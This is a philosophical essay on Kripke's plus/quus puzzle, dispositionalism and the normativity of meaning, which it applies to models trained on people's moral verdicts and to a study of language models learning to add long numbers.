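# The normativity of meaning and learning moral concepts from people's judgments

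## What does it take for a word to be used mistakenly?

The normativity of meaning is the thesis in the philosophy of language that if a word means something, there are ways people ought to use it and ways they ought not. Philosophers have argued about it since 1982, when Saul Kripke published *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, which draws from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work a puzzle about whether anybody means anything by any word. Kripke argued that facts about how a person is inclined to use a word cannot settle how to use it correctly, partly because people are inclined to make mistakes. A similar worry now arises about computer programs trained on large collections of people's moral judgments. Such a program may learn the moral concept that people have, or it may learn their mistakes in applying it. Both discussions depend on what counts as a mistake in using a word.

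The word "green" applies correctly to limes and emeralds, but not to anything blue or red. Philosophers call the set of things to which a word correctly applies its *extension*. A word's *correctness condition* is what must be true of a thing for the word to apply to it correctly. For "green", the condition is that the thing is green. Boghossian (1989) pointed out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that meaning something by a word does not guarantee that a speaker will apply it correctly, only that there is a fact about whether each use is correct.

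Suppose a shopper calls a blue scarf "green" because she sees it under a yellow lamp. This is a mistake because she means green by "green". If she had meant "green or blue", her remark would have been true. A mistake and an unusual meaning can therefore produce the same words, so calling the remark a mistake assumes something about what she meant.

"Plus" has an extension too, though its members are triples of numbers: 2, 2 and 4 form one, and 57, 68 and 125 form another. There is no end to them. The same goes for ordinary words, since "horse", in Boghossian's example, applies to horses on Alpha Centauri as much as to any that a speaker will ever meet. (Whether "correct" means anything more than "true" here is a matter of dispute. Boghossian, in *Is Meaning Normative?*, later wrote that he had underestimated the case for thinking that it does not. A word can have an extension, and a speaker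 can get it wrong, either way.)

The last basic notion is a *disposition*, which is what someone or something would do in given circumstances. A glass is fragile because it would break if a rock struck it, even if nothing ever strikes it. People also have dispositions to use words in certain ways. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, a child's parents reward her for saying "table" in front of tables and correct her when she says it in front of chairs, until she says it of tables she has never seen. Her dispositions cover more cases than her past uses of the word, so they are a natural place to look for what she means. *Dispositionalism* is the view that these dispositions determine what she means. Kripke rejected it, partly because she may also be disposed to say "table" of the wrong things.

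### Plus and quus

Kripke's puzzle starts from a sum. Suppose that a speaker, Jones, has never added numbers as large as 57. (The figure is arbitrary, but a finite person has done only finitely many sums, so for everybody there is some such number.) Somebody asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic then tells him that, going by what he has always meant by "plus", he should have answered 5. In the past, according to the sceptic, Jones used "plus" for a different function, *quus*, which works like this:

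$$x \text{ quus } y = x + y \quad \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57$$

$$x \text{ quus } y = 5 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

Every answer Jones has given fits both plus and quus. When he said that 12 plus 10 is 22, his answer was right for both functions. We can't tell from his past answers which function he meant, because the two give different results only for sums he has not yet done.

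In *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, Miller distinguishes two ways in which "125" seems correct. It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic does not dispute. It is also correct in a "metalinguistic" sense if Jones's sign stands for addition. The sceptic denies only that Jones is entitled to this second claim.

The same problem arises for words that have nothing to do with numbers. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, repeats Kripke's example of the "tabair", which is either a chair at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a table anywhere else. Someone who has never been to Paris has so far used "table" in a way that fits tables and tabairs equally well. Rules of this sort are *quus-like*, meaning that they agree with the intended rule in every case so far but differ from it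 in other cases.

Jones might reply that he learned "plus" as a procedure, not from a list of answers. To add two numbers, he counts out one heap of marbles and then another, pushes the heaps together and counts the lot. But the procedure relies on the word "count", and Jones has counted only finitely many heaps. The sceptic can suggest that by "count" Jones meant *quount*, which matches counting for the heaps he has met but not for larger ones. Any rule Jones gives to explain what he meant by "count" will contain other words, which the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way.

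The sceptic asks whether any fact about Jones makes it true that he meant plus rather than quus. Kripke allows that the quus hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, something about Jones must make it false. To rule out ordinary ignorance, the sceptic grants Jones a perfect memory, faultless calculation and access to every fact about his past behaviour and mental life. If no fact makes it true that Jones meant plus, even a perfect memory would not help him, because there would be nothing for him to remember.

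Verheggen describes a disagreement about the role of knowledge in the sceptic's argument. Miller treats the sceptic's talk of certainty and justification as a dramatic device, while Hannah Ginsborg thinks the argument begins from Jones's inability to know that "125" continues his earlier uses correctly. Even on Ginsborg's reading, however, the argument ends in a conclusion about what there is, namely that there is no such thing as meaning something by a word.

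Replying on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke concedes that no fact about Jones meets the sceptic's demand, and he appeals instead to the practice of a community. Other speakers may say that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, and they may correct him when his answers differ.

### Predicting verdicts

A *verdict* is a person's actual judgment on a case, such as "that was wrong". A *verdict predictor* is a program that researchers train on recorded verdicts to predict what people say about new cases. The researchers collect descriptions of actions, ask people to judge them, and label each description with the answer. The program guesses the label for a description, a scoring rule compares the guess with the actual label, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program to bring its guesses closer to the labels. This process repeats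 many times. Finally, the researchers test the program on cases that they kept out of the training.

The score depends only on the labels, so a guess that matches the answer of someone who was tired or misread the description scores as well as a guess that matches a careful answer.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) provides a clear example of the method. Its data came from the Moral Machine, a website that presents visitors with crashes that a self-driving car cannot avoid and asks whom the car should spare. Each session has thirteen scenarios. The researchers took ten thousand respondents, trained the model on each person's first eight choices, and measured how well it predicted the other five. The test counted a prediction as correct if it matched the respondent's choice, even if the respondent had chosen carelessly in nine of the thirteen scenarios.

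Jiang and colleagues presented a more ambitious system, Delphi, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). It is a neural network that gives moral judgments on everyday situations described in ordinary English. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), which tried to identify the moral theory closest to Delphi's answers, reports that Delphi was trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments, compiled from five existing collections. Delphi's makers called their approach descriptive and noted that the data represent the values and judgments of the crowdworkers who supplied them.

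A predictor that does well on new cases might be tracking what people say, what they would say under better conditions, such as with more time or fuller information, or what their concept applies to. For a moral predictor, the third would be the extension of "wrong" as people mean it, though some philosophers deny that "wrong" has an extension in the way that "green" does.

What people would say in better conditions often matches the extensions of their words, but not always. Under the yellow lamp people call the blue scarf "green", and in daylight they would correctly call it "blue". Many people once called whales fish, however, and a longer, calmer look at a whale would not have changed their minds. They were mistaken if by "fish" they meant a certain biological kind, and it took anatomy to show this, but they were right if they meant anything that swims and has fins. So it matters a good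 deal what "better conditions" include, and it is not obvious how to decide that without first deciding what people meant.

A high score does not show which of these a system tracks, at least when they all agree on the test cases. One of the collections behind Delphi, ETHICS, includes a section on commonsense morality that is meant to capture intuitions about unambiguous situations. Such cases are attractive because people are less likely to be wrong about them. But, as with 12 + 10, different rules can give the same answer. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* encounters this difficulty with moral theories. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, and a deontologist, who judges them by duties, would probably both say that killing four people is worse than killing one. If a system gives that answer too, this does not show which theory, if either, is closer to its other answers.

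Researchers have drawn different conclusions from the gap between prediction and correctness. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi paper, argues that training a morality model on crowd-sourced judgments without an ethical framework rests on a category error. One reading is that a record of what people say is the wrong sort of thing to yield prescriptions about what to do. That seems right, but people's verdicts could still be good evidence about the concept behind them, just as their remarks about scarves are good evidence about what "green" means. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, worked with the same Moral Machine data and had the more modest concern that a model may predict behaviour better without helping anyone understand it.

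One could ask a system both what people would do and what is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave language models scenarios about whether to report wrongdoing, varying the severity of the crime and the closeness of the people involved. It asked separately what would be morally right, what a human would do, and what the model itself would decide, and the patterns of answers diverged. So a present-day model can at least distinguish what people would do from what is right in its answers. But its answer about what is right may only be a prediction of what people say when asked that question, so it need not give the extension of anybody's moral concept.

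### One act in two wordings

An invented example will make the difference between verdicts and correct application easier to keep hold of. A nurse lies to a dying patient about whether his son is coming, so that the patient will have a calm night. Researchers describe this act in two wordings, which contain the same facts and differ in nothing morally relevant. The first wording mentions the lie and then the nurse's motive, while the second mentions the motive and then the lie. They show each wording to a large random half of the same population and ask whether the nurse did something wrong. Under the first wording 80% of people answer that she did. Under the second, 40% do. (These figures are made up and do not come from any experiment.)

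Whether or not the nurse acted wrongly, many people were mistaken under at least one of the wordings. Both wordings describe the same act, and the order in which someone tells the story cannot change whether that act was wrong. If it was wrong, the 60% who did not call it wrong under the second wording were mistaken, and if it was not, the 80% who called it wrong under the first wording were mistaken.

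That conclusion assumes that what people mean by "wrong" does not depend on how a case is described. Kripke's sceptic would challenge this assumption. Perhaps these people have a quus-like concept, *wrong-as-told*, which applies to the nurse's act when the description gives the lie first but not when it gives the motive first. On this hypothesis, the majority is right both times, and more of the recorded verdicts are correct than on any hypothesis that ignores the wording. The hypothesis is still very hard to believe, because most people who saw the two wordings side by side would presumably feel that they had to take back one of their answers, and would not defend both by pointing to the order of the sentences. But that is a claim about their dispositions, since it concerns what they would say in other circumstances.

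## Why did Kripke think dispositions cannot fix correct use?

Jones had never added 68 and 57, but he was already disposed to answer "125" if asked. If a speaker's dispositions settled what he meant, this would answer the sceptic. Kripke had three objections to this idea, based on two conditions he thought any answer to the sceptic must meet.

### Two conditions on an answer

On page 11 of his book, Kripke sets two conditions that a fact about Jones has to meet to answer the sceptic. The fact has to make it true that Jones meant plus and not quus, and it has to show, "in some sense", how he is justified in saying "125". Without that justification, the sceptic can still call Jones's answer arbitrary.

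The *extension condition* requires the fact to pick out plus, and so give the word the right extension. Most philosophers accept this condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022). Blackburn (1984), in *The individual strikes back*, wrote that to say a term has correct and incorrect applications is only to say that there is truth and falsity.

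The *justification condition* is harder to interpret. Many readers take it to be about obligation, so that what Jones means by "plus" must determine what he ought to say. Others think Kripke wanted to explain why Jones is not answering blindly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Martin Kusch's version, on which Jones's state of meaning plus must guide him to his answer, and he must be able to cite that state to defend the answer. Dispositions seem unlikely to meet the condition on either reading, because a tendency to say "125" is not obviously a reason to say it.

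Kripke's main target is a very simple form of dispositionalism. It holds that to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked for "x + y", for any numbers x and y, and that to mean quus is to be disposed to give the result of quus.

### Numbers too large to add

Jones's dispositions cover more sums than he has done, but still only finitely many. Some numbers are so long that he would die before he finished reading them. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls these numbers *inaccessible*. A shorter notation, such as exponents, doesn't solve the problem, because there would still be a largest number Jones could handle. He would also have to learn the notation through definitions, whose words must already have a meaning.

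The sceptic can now suggest instead that Jones may always have meant a function that gives the sum of any two accessible numbers and gives 5 if either number is inaccessible. Jones has no disposition to give either the sum or "5" in the inaccessible cases, so everything he is disposed to do fits both this function and addition. This is the *finitude problem*, and it rests on the extension condition because Jones's dispositions do not determine which function he means.

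A dispositionalist may appeal to what Jones would answer if he had a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke replied that nobody knows what he would answer. Such a brain might drive Jones insane, or he might start to follow a quus-like rule. The dispositionalist could add the condition that Jones carries out his intentions for the "+" sign. Jones would then give the sum if he had intended addition. But whether he intended addition is what the sceptic is asking.

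Blackburn thought that ordinary dispositions cover more cases than Kripke allowed. A fragile glass could show its fragility at infinitely many places and times. It would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before getting there. Similarly, Blackburn suggested, the answer Jones would accept for the sum of two enormous numbers is the one he would reach by repeating the procedures he is disposed to use on small ones. The idea is attractive because adding on paper takes only single-digit sums and a habit of carrying, even for numbers with a billion digits.

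The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Blackburn cannot appeal to a "procedure", because using a procedure means following a rule, and the sceptic is asking which rule Jones follows. What Jones does in the columns he can reach fits both "carry and move left" and "carry and move left until the billionth column, then write 5".

Boghossian had a different answer, which compares what would have to change in each case. The glass could be physically the same on Alpha Centauri as on Earth, but to add inaccessible numbers Jones might need a brain the size of the universe, which no finite biological creature could have. With a brain like that he would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say that Jones, as he is, has the potential to become world champion.

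This seems right about the giant brain. A dispositionalist might do better to imagine Jones with his ordinary brain but unlimited paper and time, since he only needs to attend to one column at once. That makes him more like the glass. But a man who adds columns for a million years without tiring or dying is still very different from the real Jones, and it is hard to say what he would write in the billionth column without assuming that he continues in the same way.

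### Mistakes that come out correct

The *error problem* concerns sums small enough for a speaker to work out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Smith regularly forgets to carry, so he answers "28" when asked for 19 + 19. Most people would say that he means addition but has made a mistake.

The simple dispositional theory implies that Smith hasn't made a mistake. According to the theory, the answers he is disposed to give determine which function he means, and his answers fit addition without carrying, for which 28 is correct. Any error that a speaker is reliably disposed to make would likewise become a correct use of a word with an unusual meaning.

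The natural repair is to ignore the answers that Smith gives by mistake. But to know which answers those are, the theorist must already know which function he means. It does not help to set aside the times when Smith is drunk or exhausted if he also forgets to carry on a quiet morning after a good night's sleep. (Jared Warren and others have tried to describe suitable conditions without mentioning meaning, which raises difficulties of its own.)

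The finitude problem is that the dispositional theory doesn't settle which of two functions a speaker means, and the error problem is that it gives the wrong function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore places both under the extension condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead treats error as part of the demand that meaning be normative, and Kripke gave this some support when he wrote that almost all the objections to dispositionalism "boil down" to that demand. The Stanford classification seems better, because one can describe Smith's case without the word "ought". Smith's "+" stands for addition, and 28 is not the sum of 19 and 19, but the theory implies that his "+" stands for something else. The error problem would therefore remain even if meaning had no implications for what anyone ought to say.

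Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, accepts that the two problems refute the theory Kripke discussed, but he thinks it was a poor theory to begin with, because nobody should suppose that to mean *prime* by "prime" is to be disposed to tell, of every number, whether it is prime. Båve ties meaning to much easier tasks. For instance, someone has the concept of conjunction if she would infer "grass is green" from "snow is white and grass is green" when she considered the inference and had no reason against it, and likewise for other pairs of propositions. People who make mistakes in addition, such as forgetting to carry, do not make comparable mistakes in these inferences.

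This is a good reply to the error problem, at least for words like "and". It is less clear that it deals with finitude, because Båve's condition covers every pair of propositions, including propositions too long for anybody to consider. For those, his account seems to need the sort of claim about impossible abilities that Boghossian rejected in the case of Jones.

### What Jones will say and what he should say

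Kripke's remaining objection would apply even if Jones were disposed to answer every sum correctly. If Jones means addition by "+", the dispositionalist concludes that he *will* answer "125". Kripke replies (p. 37) that Jones *should* answer "125" if he intends to keep to his past meaning, even if fatigue or a slip leads him to say something else. Kripke calls the relation of meaning to future action "normative, not descriptive".

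This objection rests on the justification condition, and it is only as strong as the claim that meaning is normative, which many philosophers deny. Boghossian doubts the claim too, and he adds that even if the concept of meaning were normative, meaning something could still consist in having a disposition. In his comparison, a utilitarian can hold that an act is good because it leads to the greatest happiness and still admit that the concept of goodness is not the concept of producing happiness.

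Boghossian thinks Kripke's objection is partly right, but he replaces it with one about explanation. Suppose Jones looks at 68 + 57 and is ready to say "125", but keeps quiet. He is disposed to say it partly because he means plus by "+". If meaning plus were the disposition, the disposition would have to explain itself, which is impossible.

A dispositionalist could reply that a general disposition explains a particular one, much as a man's timidity explains why he is inclined to avoid a particular dog. But then the general disposition has to be more than a list of particular ones. Something in Jones would have to produce his readiness to answer each sum, and the sceptic would ask why having it amounts to meaning addition by "plus".

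### Rival principles

The sceptic has a general reply to any theory meant to solve the finitude and error problems. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a dilemma. Whatever fact someone offers about Jones, the sceptic reinterprets it, as he did with "count". The opponent can offer another fact, which the sceptic also reinterprets, or insist that some fact can't be reinterpreted, which leaves it a mystery why.

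A dispositional theory needs both a list of what a speaker is disposed to do and a principle for getting from that list to a meaning. Suppose that Smith does a hundred sums. He correctly answers the eighty that involve no carrying, but forgets to carry in the other twenty. One principle is that a speaker means whichever commonly taught function fits most of his answers, in which case Smith means addition and has made twenty mistakes. Another is that a speaker means the simplest function that fits all of his answers, in which case Smith means addition without carrying and has made no mistakes. Both principles start from the same hundred answers, so we cannot tell from the answers which principle to use.

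Jones's case is similar. One principle extends his answers to inaccessible numbers by giving the sum, and another extends them by giving 5. If the dispositionalist says that Jones intended the first principle, she has assumed what she set out to explain. She might say instead that addition is a more natural function than its rivals, as David Lewis proposed, but this relies on something besides Jones's dispositions.

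Boghossian takes a serious objection to the sceptic from Scott Soames. One of the principles may be true even though nobody could work this out by reflecting on the concept of meaning, just as nobody could have learned that water is H2O by reflecting on the concept of water. According to Soames, Kripke may have shown that we cannot deduce what Jones meant from facts about his behaviour and dispositions, but those facts may still settle what he meant.

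Boghossian agrees that Kripke conflated these claims, and he defends a more modest conclusion. If only naturalistic facts (physical and functional facts, described without mention of meaning or thought) can settle what Jones means, then what Jones means is indeterminate. This conclusion is compatible with the view that meaning is a further fact in its own right. Boghossian directs his argument even at the weakest form of dispositionalism, the view that any difference in meaning requires some difference in dispositions.

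Soames's objection blocks the step from "we cannot deduce it" to "there is no fact", although the comparison with water helps the dispositionalist less. Chemists could test the hypothesis that water is H2O against its rivals by experiment. But two principles for reading meanings off dispositions agree about everything Jones would ever do, so no experiment on Jones could favour one of them.

### Broken adders and working quadders

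A dispositionalist might suggest that Jones means plus because he works like an adding machine, which doesn't lose concentration. Kripke discusses this idea on pages 32 to 35 of his book, and Feser (2012) summarizes the difficulty with it in *Kripke contra computationalism*. Suppose a machine has always printed sums, then prints "5" when somebody enters larger numbers than before. It may be an adding machine that has broken down or a quadding machine in good order. Whether "5" is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, which is what we were trying to determine.

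A car's six-wheel mechanical odometer, for example, rolls over from 999,999 to 000,000. We could say that it has failed to count to a million, or that it has correctly counted in a cycle of a million. We cannot find out which by watching the wheels or taking the odometer apart, because a manufacturer could have wanted either and built exactly the same device. We could ask the manufacturer, but then the answer depends on someone's intention, and the sceptic will ask what the manufacturer meant by "count".

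Building a better machine does not avoid the problem either. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, a chapter on this part of Kripke's work, points out that any physical computer realizes its abstract design imperfectly. Anyone who says that a physical machine computes addition is therefore disregarding some of what it does or would do, such as what happens when it overheats. They cannot work out what to disregard from the machine's behaviour alone.

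### Networks that add

This question also arises in practice with neural networks. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use*, trained six language models, all small by current standards, to add. Each model saw 50,000 training sums with numbers up to a certain length, from 6 digits for the smallest models to 30 for the largest. The researchers then tested it on numbers up to that length, one or two digits longer, and three or four digits longer. They counted an answer as right only if every digit was right.

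The researchers also gave the models more help with numbers. Three models received a *column decoder*, which takes in each number's value and its separate digits and writes the answer from the last digit to the first. For the other three, the researchers added numerical information to the ordinary text and trained the models on side tasks such as tracking carries. This approach is listed in the table as *added number features*. They separately tried Abacus, an existing method that labels each digit with its column, on one model, Qwen3-0.6B. The percentages are averages over three training runs.

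| Model | Longest numbers in training | Method | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Plain text | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | Plain text | 36.4% | 0% | 0% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | Column decoder | 100% | 59.0% | 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Plain text | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
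| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Plain text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Added number features | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Plain text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Added number features | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Abacus | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Plain text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
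| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Added number features | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

Every model did much worse on longer numbers, and no remedy prevented this. (The paper describes all the models as near ceiling on the lengths they trained on. That fits most of the rows, but not the plain versions of GPT-2, OPT-125M and Qwen3-0.6B.)

In another test, Barman and colleagues wrote an addition rule into the prompt for some larger models and asked them to apply it one digit at a time. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct answers came with correct intermediate steps, so a model may give the right sum without following the rule it was given.

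Barman and colleagues lean towards the view that these networks have learned some function other than addition, rather than that they add but make mistakes. They argue that if a model had acquired the addition rule, its accuracy on longer numbers should hold up or decline gradually as it reached the limits of its memory and precision. They take a sudden collapse in accuracy to be what the plus/quus problem predicts.

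But Kripke's sceptic makes no such prediction. If a network trained on six-digit numbers had answered every ten-digit sum perfectly, its answers would still have fitted a function that differs from addition starting at eleven digits. The collapse is ordinary but inconclusive evidence about what the networks do. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display also fails abruptly at the ninth digit, yet most people would say it adds.

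The accuracies don't show what function, if any, the answers followed. A score of 0% shows only that they were wrong as sums. A full list of the answers would not be enough either. In these tests each trained network always gives the same answer to the same sum, so some function matches everything it does. As in Smith's case, the network never errs when measured against that function, no matter how many long sums it gets wrong when measured against addition.

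Abacus does not supply a method for carrying or for adding a column, but it raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on the longest numbers from 0% to 34.2%. This suggests that part of the difficulty was lining up the digits, which looks more like an obstacle to adding than like computing a different function. But the Abacus version was trained separately, so its success does not show that the plain version had learned to add.

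It would help to know how the networks get their answers. Barman and colleagues looked for the last digit of the sum in Llama-3.2-1B's internal state just before the model answers. In the plain version, they could read off the digit only 12.7% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With the added number features this rose to 84.8%, but the model still failed on longer numbers. They acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate trouble representing long numbers from trouble applying the addition procedure.

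If researchers found that a network added column by column and failed only when it lost track of the columns, they could reasonably call it an adder that makes mistakes. If they found a collection of shortcuts for numbers of particular lengths, it would be better to say that the network computes another function. The sceptic could still ask why some of the network's behaviour counts as losing track, and to answer, the researchers would have to appeal to what they had built the network to do.

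Barman and colleagues can at least say which answers are wrong as sums, because arithmetic determines the correct ones. They chose their tasks partly for this reason. Researchers who train a program on people's moral verdicts have no list of right answers, independent of those verdicts, to check the program's answers against.

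## Does meaning imply how a word ought to be used?

Kripke's last objection to dispositionalism was that Jones *should* answer "125" if he intends to keep to what he meant by "plus", whatever he is disposed to say. *Normativism* is the view that meaning essentially involves norms, so a word could not mean anything unless there were ways people ought to use it. *Anti-normativists* agree that words have correctness conditions, but deny that these conditions alone imply anything about what a speaker ought to do.

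### Two kinds of norm

The slogan "meaning is normative" can stand for two claims, which Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss distinguish in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009). Glüer and Wikforss are anti-normativists, and their survey of the debate also argues for that view. A *meaning-engendered norm* holds because a word already has a certain meaning. For example, if "green" means green, it may follow that nobody ought to call a blue scarf "green". A *meaning-determining norm* gives a word its meaning, much as the rules of chess make a carved piece of wood a bishop.

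The view that norms determine meaning faces a regress, which Petit (2017) takes from Glüer and Wikforss in *Meaning as a Normative Stance*. To follow a rule rather than just happen to conform to it, a speaker seems to need to reason. She intends to conform to the rule, judges that saying "green" here would conform to it, and so says "green". But if rules also give her judgments their meaning, she needs a second rule to make that judgment, a third to apply the second, and so on. Petit doubts that following a rule requires such reasoning.

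Verheggen (2011), in *Semantic Normativity and Naturalism*, reaches a similar conclusion from the sceptic's ability to reinterpret any rule. A rule could avoid reinterpretation only if it already had a definite meaning, and then we would have to ask where that meaning came from.

Kripke's claim is about meaning-engendered norms, because he infers what Jones should say from what Jones meant. Most of the later dispute is also about such norms.

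### From "correct" to "ought"

The best-known argument for meaning-engendered norms comes from Boghossian's 1989 paper. It has three steps:

1. "Green" means green for a certain speaker.
2. So it is correct for her to apply "green" to a thing only if the thing is green.
3. So she ought to apply "green" to a thing only if the thing is green.

In this argument, applying a word means asserting that it is true of something. A shopper who asks whether a scarf is green has used the word "green" without applying it. Both sides accept the argument's second step but disagree about the third.

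They also disagree about how strong an "ought" Boghossian had in mind. He wrote that if "horse" means horse, a speaker "ought to be motivated to apply the expression only to horses". Verheggen observes that this suggests a *categorical* ought, which holds whatever the speaker wants. A *hypothetical* ought depends on the speaker's aims, as in "if you want to tell the truth, you should call only green things 'green'". Boghossian later said he never intended the categorical reading, and he gave up the claim that the meanings of words are normative in this way.

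The position of the "ought" in the third step also matters. Philosophers often write the step with "if and only if", since "green" correctly applies to all green things and to nothing else. The "ought" can then go in any of three places.

| Position of "ought" | The claim | What it commits the speaker to |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | If "green" means green for her, then (she ought to apply it to a thing) if and only if the thing is green. | She must call each green thing "green". |
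| Intermediate | If "green" means green for her, then she ought to see to it that (she applies it to a thing if and only if the thing is green). | She must make her use of the word match the colours of things. |
| Wide | She ought to see to it that (if "green" means green for her, she applies it to a thing if and only if the thing is green). | She must either make her use match the colours of things or stop meaning green by "green". |

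With the narrow position, we can conclude that a speaker who is looking at a lime ought to call it "green". The intermediate position makes the duty depend on what she means by the word, but not on the colour of what she is looking at. (Taken literally, it would also allow a shopper who has called a blue scarf "green" to put things right by dyeing it.)

Under the wide position, she can always comply by giving up the word's usual meaning instead. That makes the duty easier to accept, but it weakens the argument, because a duty in this form holds whatever "green" means to her and so doesn't follow from her meaning green by it.

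Anandi Hattiangadi, a leading anti-normativist, objected in her 2007 book *Oughts and Thoughts* that nobody could apply "green" to every green thing, because there are too many. If people have only the duties they are able to carry out, then nobody has a duty to do this. Daniel Whiting, who defends normativism, replied in the same year by going back to the "only if" version, on which a speaker ought to apply "green" to a thing only if it is green.

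With the "ought" in the narrow position, Whiting's principle is too weak. It implies that a shopper has no duty to call a blue scarf "green", but it does not forbid her to do so. In the same way, a rule that a passenger has to show her ticket only if an inspector asks does not forbid her to show it at other times. Ginsborg (2010), in a review of Hattiangadi's book, suggests saying directly that if a thing is not green, the speaker ought not to apply "green" to it.

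Whiting later replaced "ought" with "may" in *What is the Normativity of Meaning?*. His principle there is that a speaker may apply "red" to a thing if and only if it is red. He takes this to be equivalent to saying that she ought not to apply "red" to a thing if and only if it is not red. Under this principle, a shopper looking at a lime may call it "green" or say nothing, but she may not call a blue scarf "green".

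Normativists can answer the objection about the leaves by dropping the impossible duty, which came from how philosophers had worded the norm. But they still have to show that a prohibition on calling blue things "green" follows from the word's meaning.

### Sorting and requiring

Hattiangadi's main objection is that meeting a standard is different from having a duty to meet it. An egg must reach a certain weight to meet a packer's standard for "large", but nobody has done anything wrong if it is lighter. In the same way, she thinks, the meaning of "green" gives us a standard for sorting uses of the word into correct and incorrect. To call a use correct is only to say that the word is true of the thing it is applied to, or refers to it. A speaker may have good reason to use the word correctly, but that reason doesn't come from the standard.

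Glüer and Wikforss similarly say that the word "correct" has both a normative and a non-normative use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* quotes three senses from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, including "true or accurate, agreeing with facts" and "proper or appropriate in a particular situation". If the second step of Boghossian's argument uses "correct" to mean "true or accurate", the third step doesn't follow.

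We can derive an "ought" from a word's meaning by adding a norm, such as a duty to speak the truth, but we can do the same with any way of sorting things. In Glüer and Wikforss's example, if there were a norm that everybody ought to kick tables, then something's being a table would imply that people ought to kick it, but we wouldn't conclude that tables are normative.

Verheggen thinks that this comparison assumes what it should prove. Things can be tables without any norm, but the dispute is about whether uses of a word can be correct or incorrect without one. Other normativists, including Whiting, reply that "correct" is an evaluative word wherever it occurs. They borrow Gideon Rosen's distinction between what makes something correct and its being correct. A pianist plays the *Moonlight Sonata* correctly because she plays certain notes. Someone who calls her performance correct says not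 only that she played those notes but also that they are the ones that make a performance of the piece correct. Likewise, on this view, truth may be what makes a use of "green" correct, but calling the use correct adds something normative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Glüer and Wikforss has a good answer. Even if there are two notions of correctness, one normative and one not, both sort every use of "green" the same way. So normativists have to explain what the normative notion contributes to a theory of meaning that the other cannot. We can say what "The scarf is green" means, when it is true and what follows from it without mentioning what anybody ought to say. This does not prove that "correct" is non-normative here, and Verheggen thinks Whiting has shown that his opponents haven't proved it either. But normativists are the ones who want to get from the second step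 to the third, so they need a further argument.

### Speakers who do not care about the truth

It is sometimes all right to lie, which seems to conflict with a duty to apply words correctly. Whiting replies that other considerations can outweigh this duty. In his example, a woman should call a blue thing "red" if that is the only way to save her children's lives. People treat promises in the same way. A man who misses a promised lunch to take his son to hospital had a duty to be at the lunch, but his duty to his son was more important.

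Hattiangadi responds that a duty of this kind doesn't disappear just because someone has no wish to fulfil it. The man still ought to go to the lunch even if he doesn't feel like it. But if neither a speaker nor her audience cares whether she speaks the truth, Hattiangadi thinks the speaker has no duty to apply "green" correctly. On this view, the apparent duty was only advice for people who want to speak truly. Liebesman's *The Normativity of Meaning* quotes a passage in which Hattiangadi compares this with the weather. People ought to carry umbrellas in the rain, but a theory of rain doesn't have to explain why.

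Whiting thinks the cases differ. A woman who stops caring about staying dry and walks out into the rain has done nothing incorrect. But if she calls a poor man "rich" because she doesn't want to tell the truth, she has used the word incorrectly and so, in his view, broken a semantic duty, even if not a serious one.

Verheggen accepts that there is a difference but doesn't think it supports Whiting's argument. The woman has said something false, and there may be moral or practical reasons to criticize her for it. But it is hard to see what further criticism would be purely about meaning. In Verheggen's example, someone points at a lawn and says "This grass is red", just because she feels like it. She chose the word because of what it means, so she hasn't misunderstood it or taken it for another word. Verheggen seems right. Whiting's argument works only if using "rich" incorrectly is more than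 using it falsely, which anti-normativists deny.

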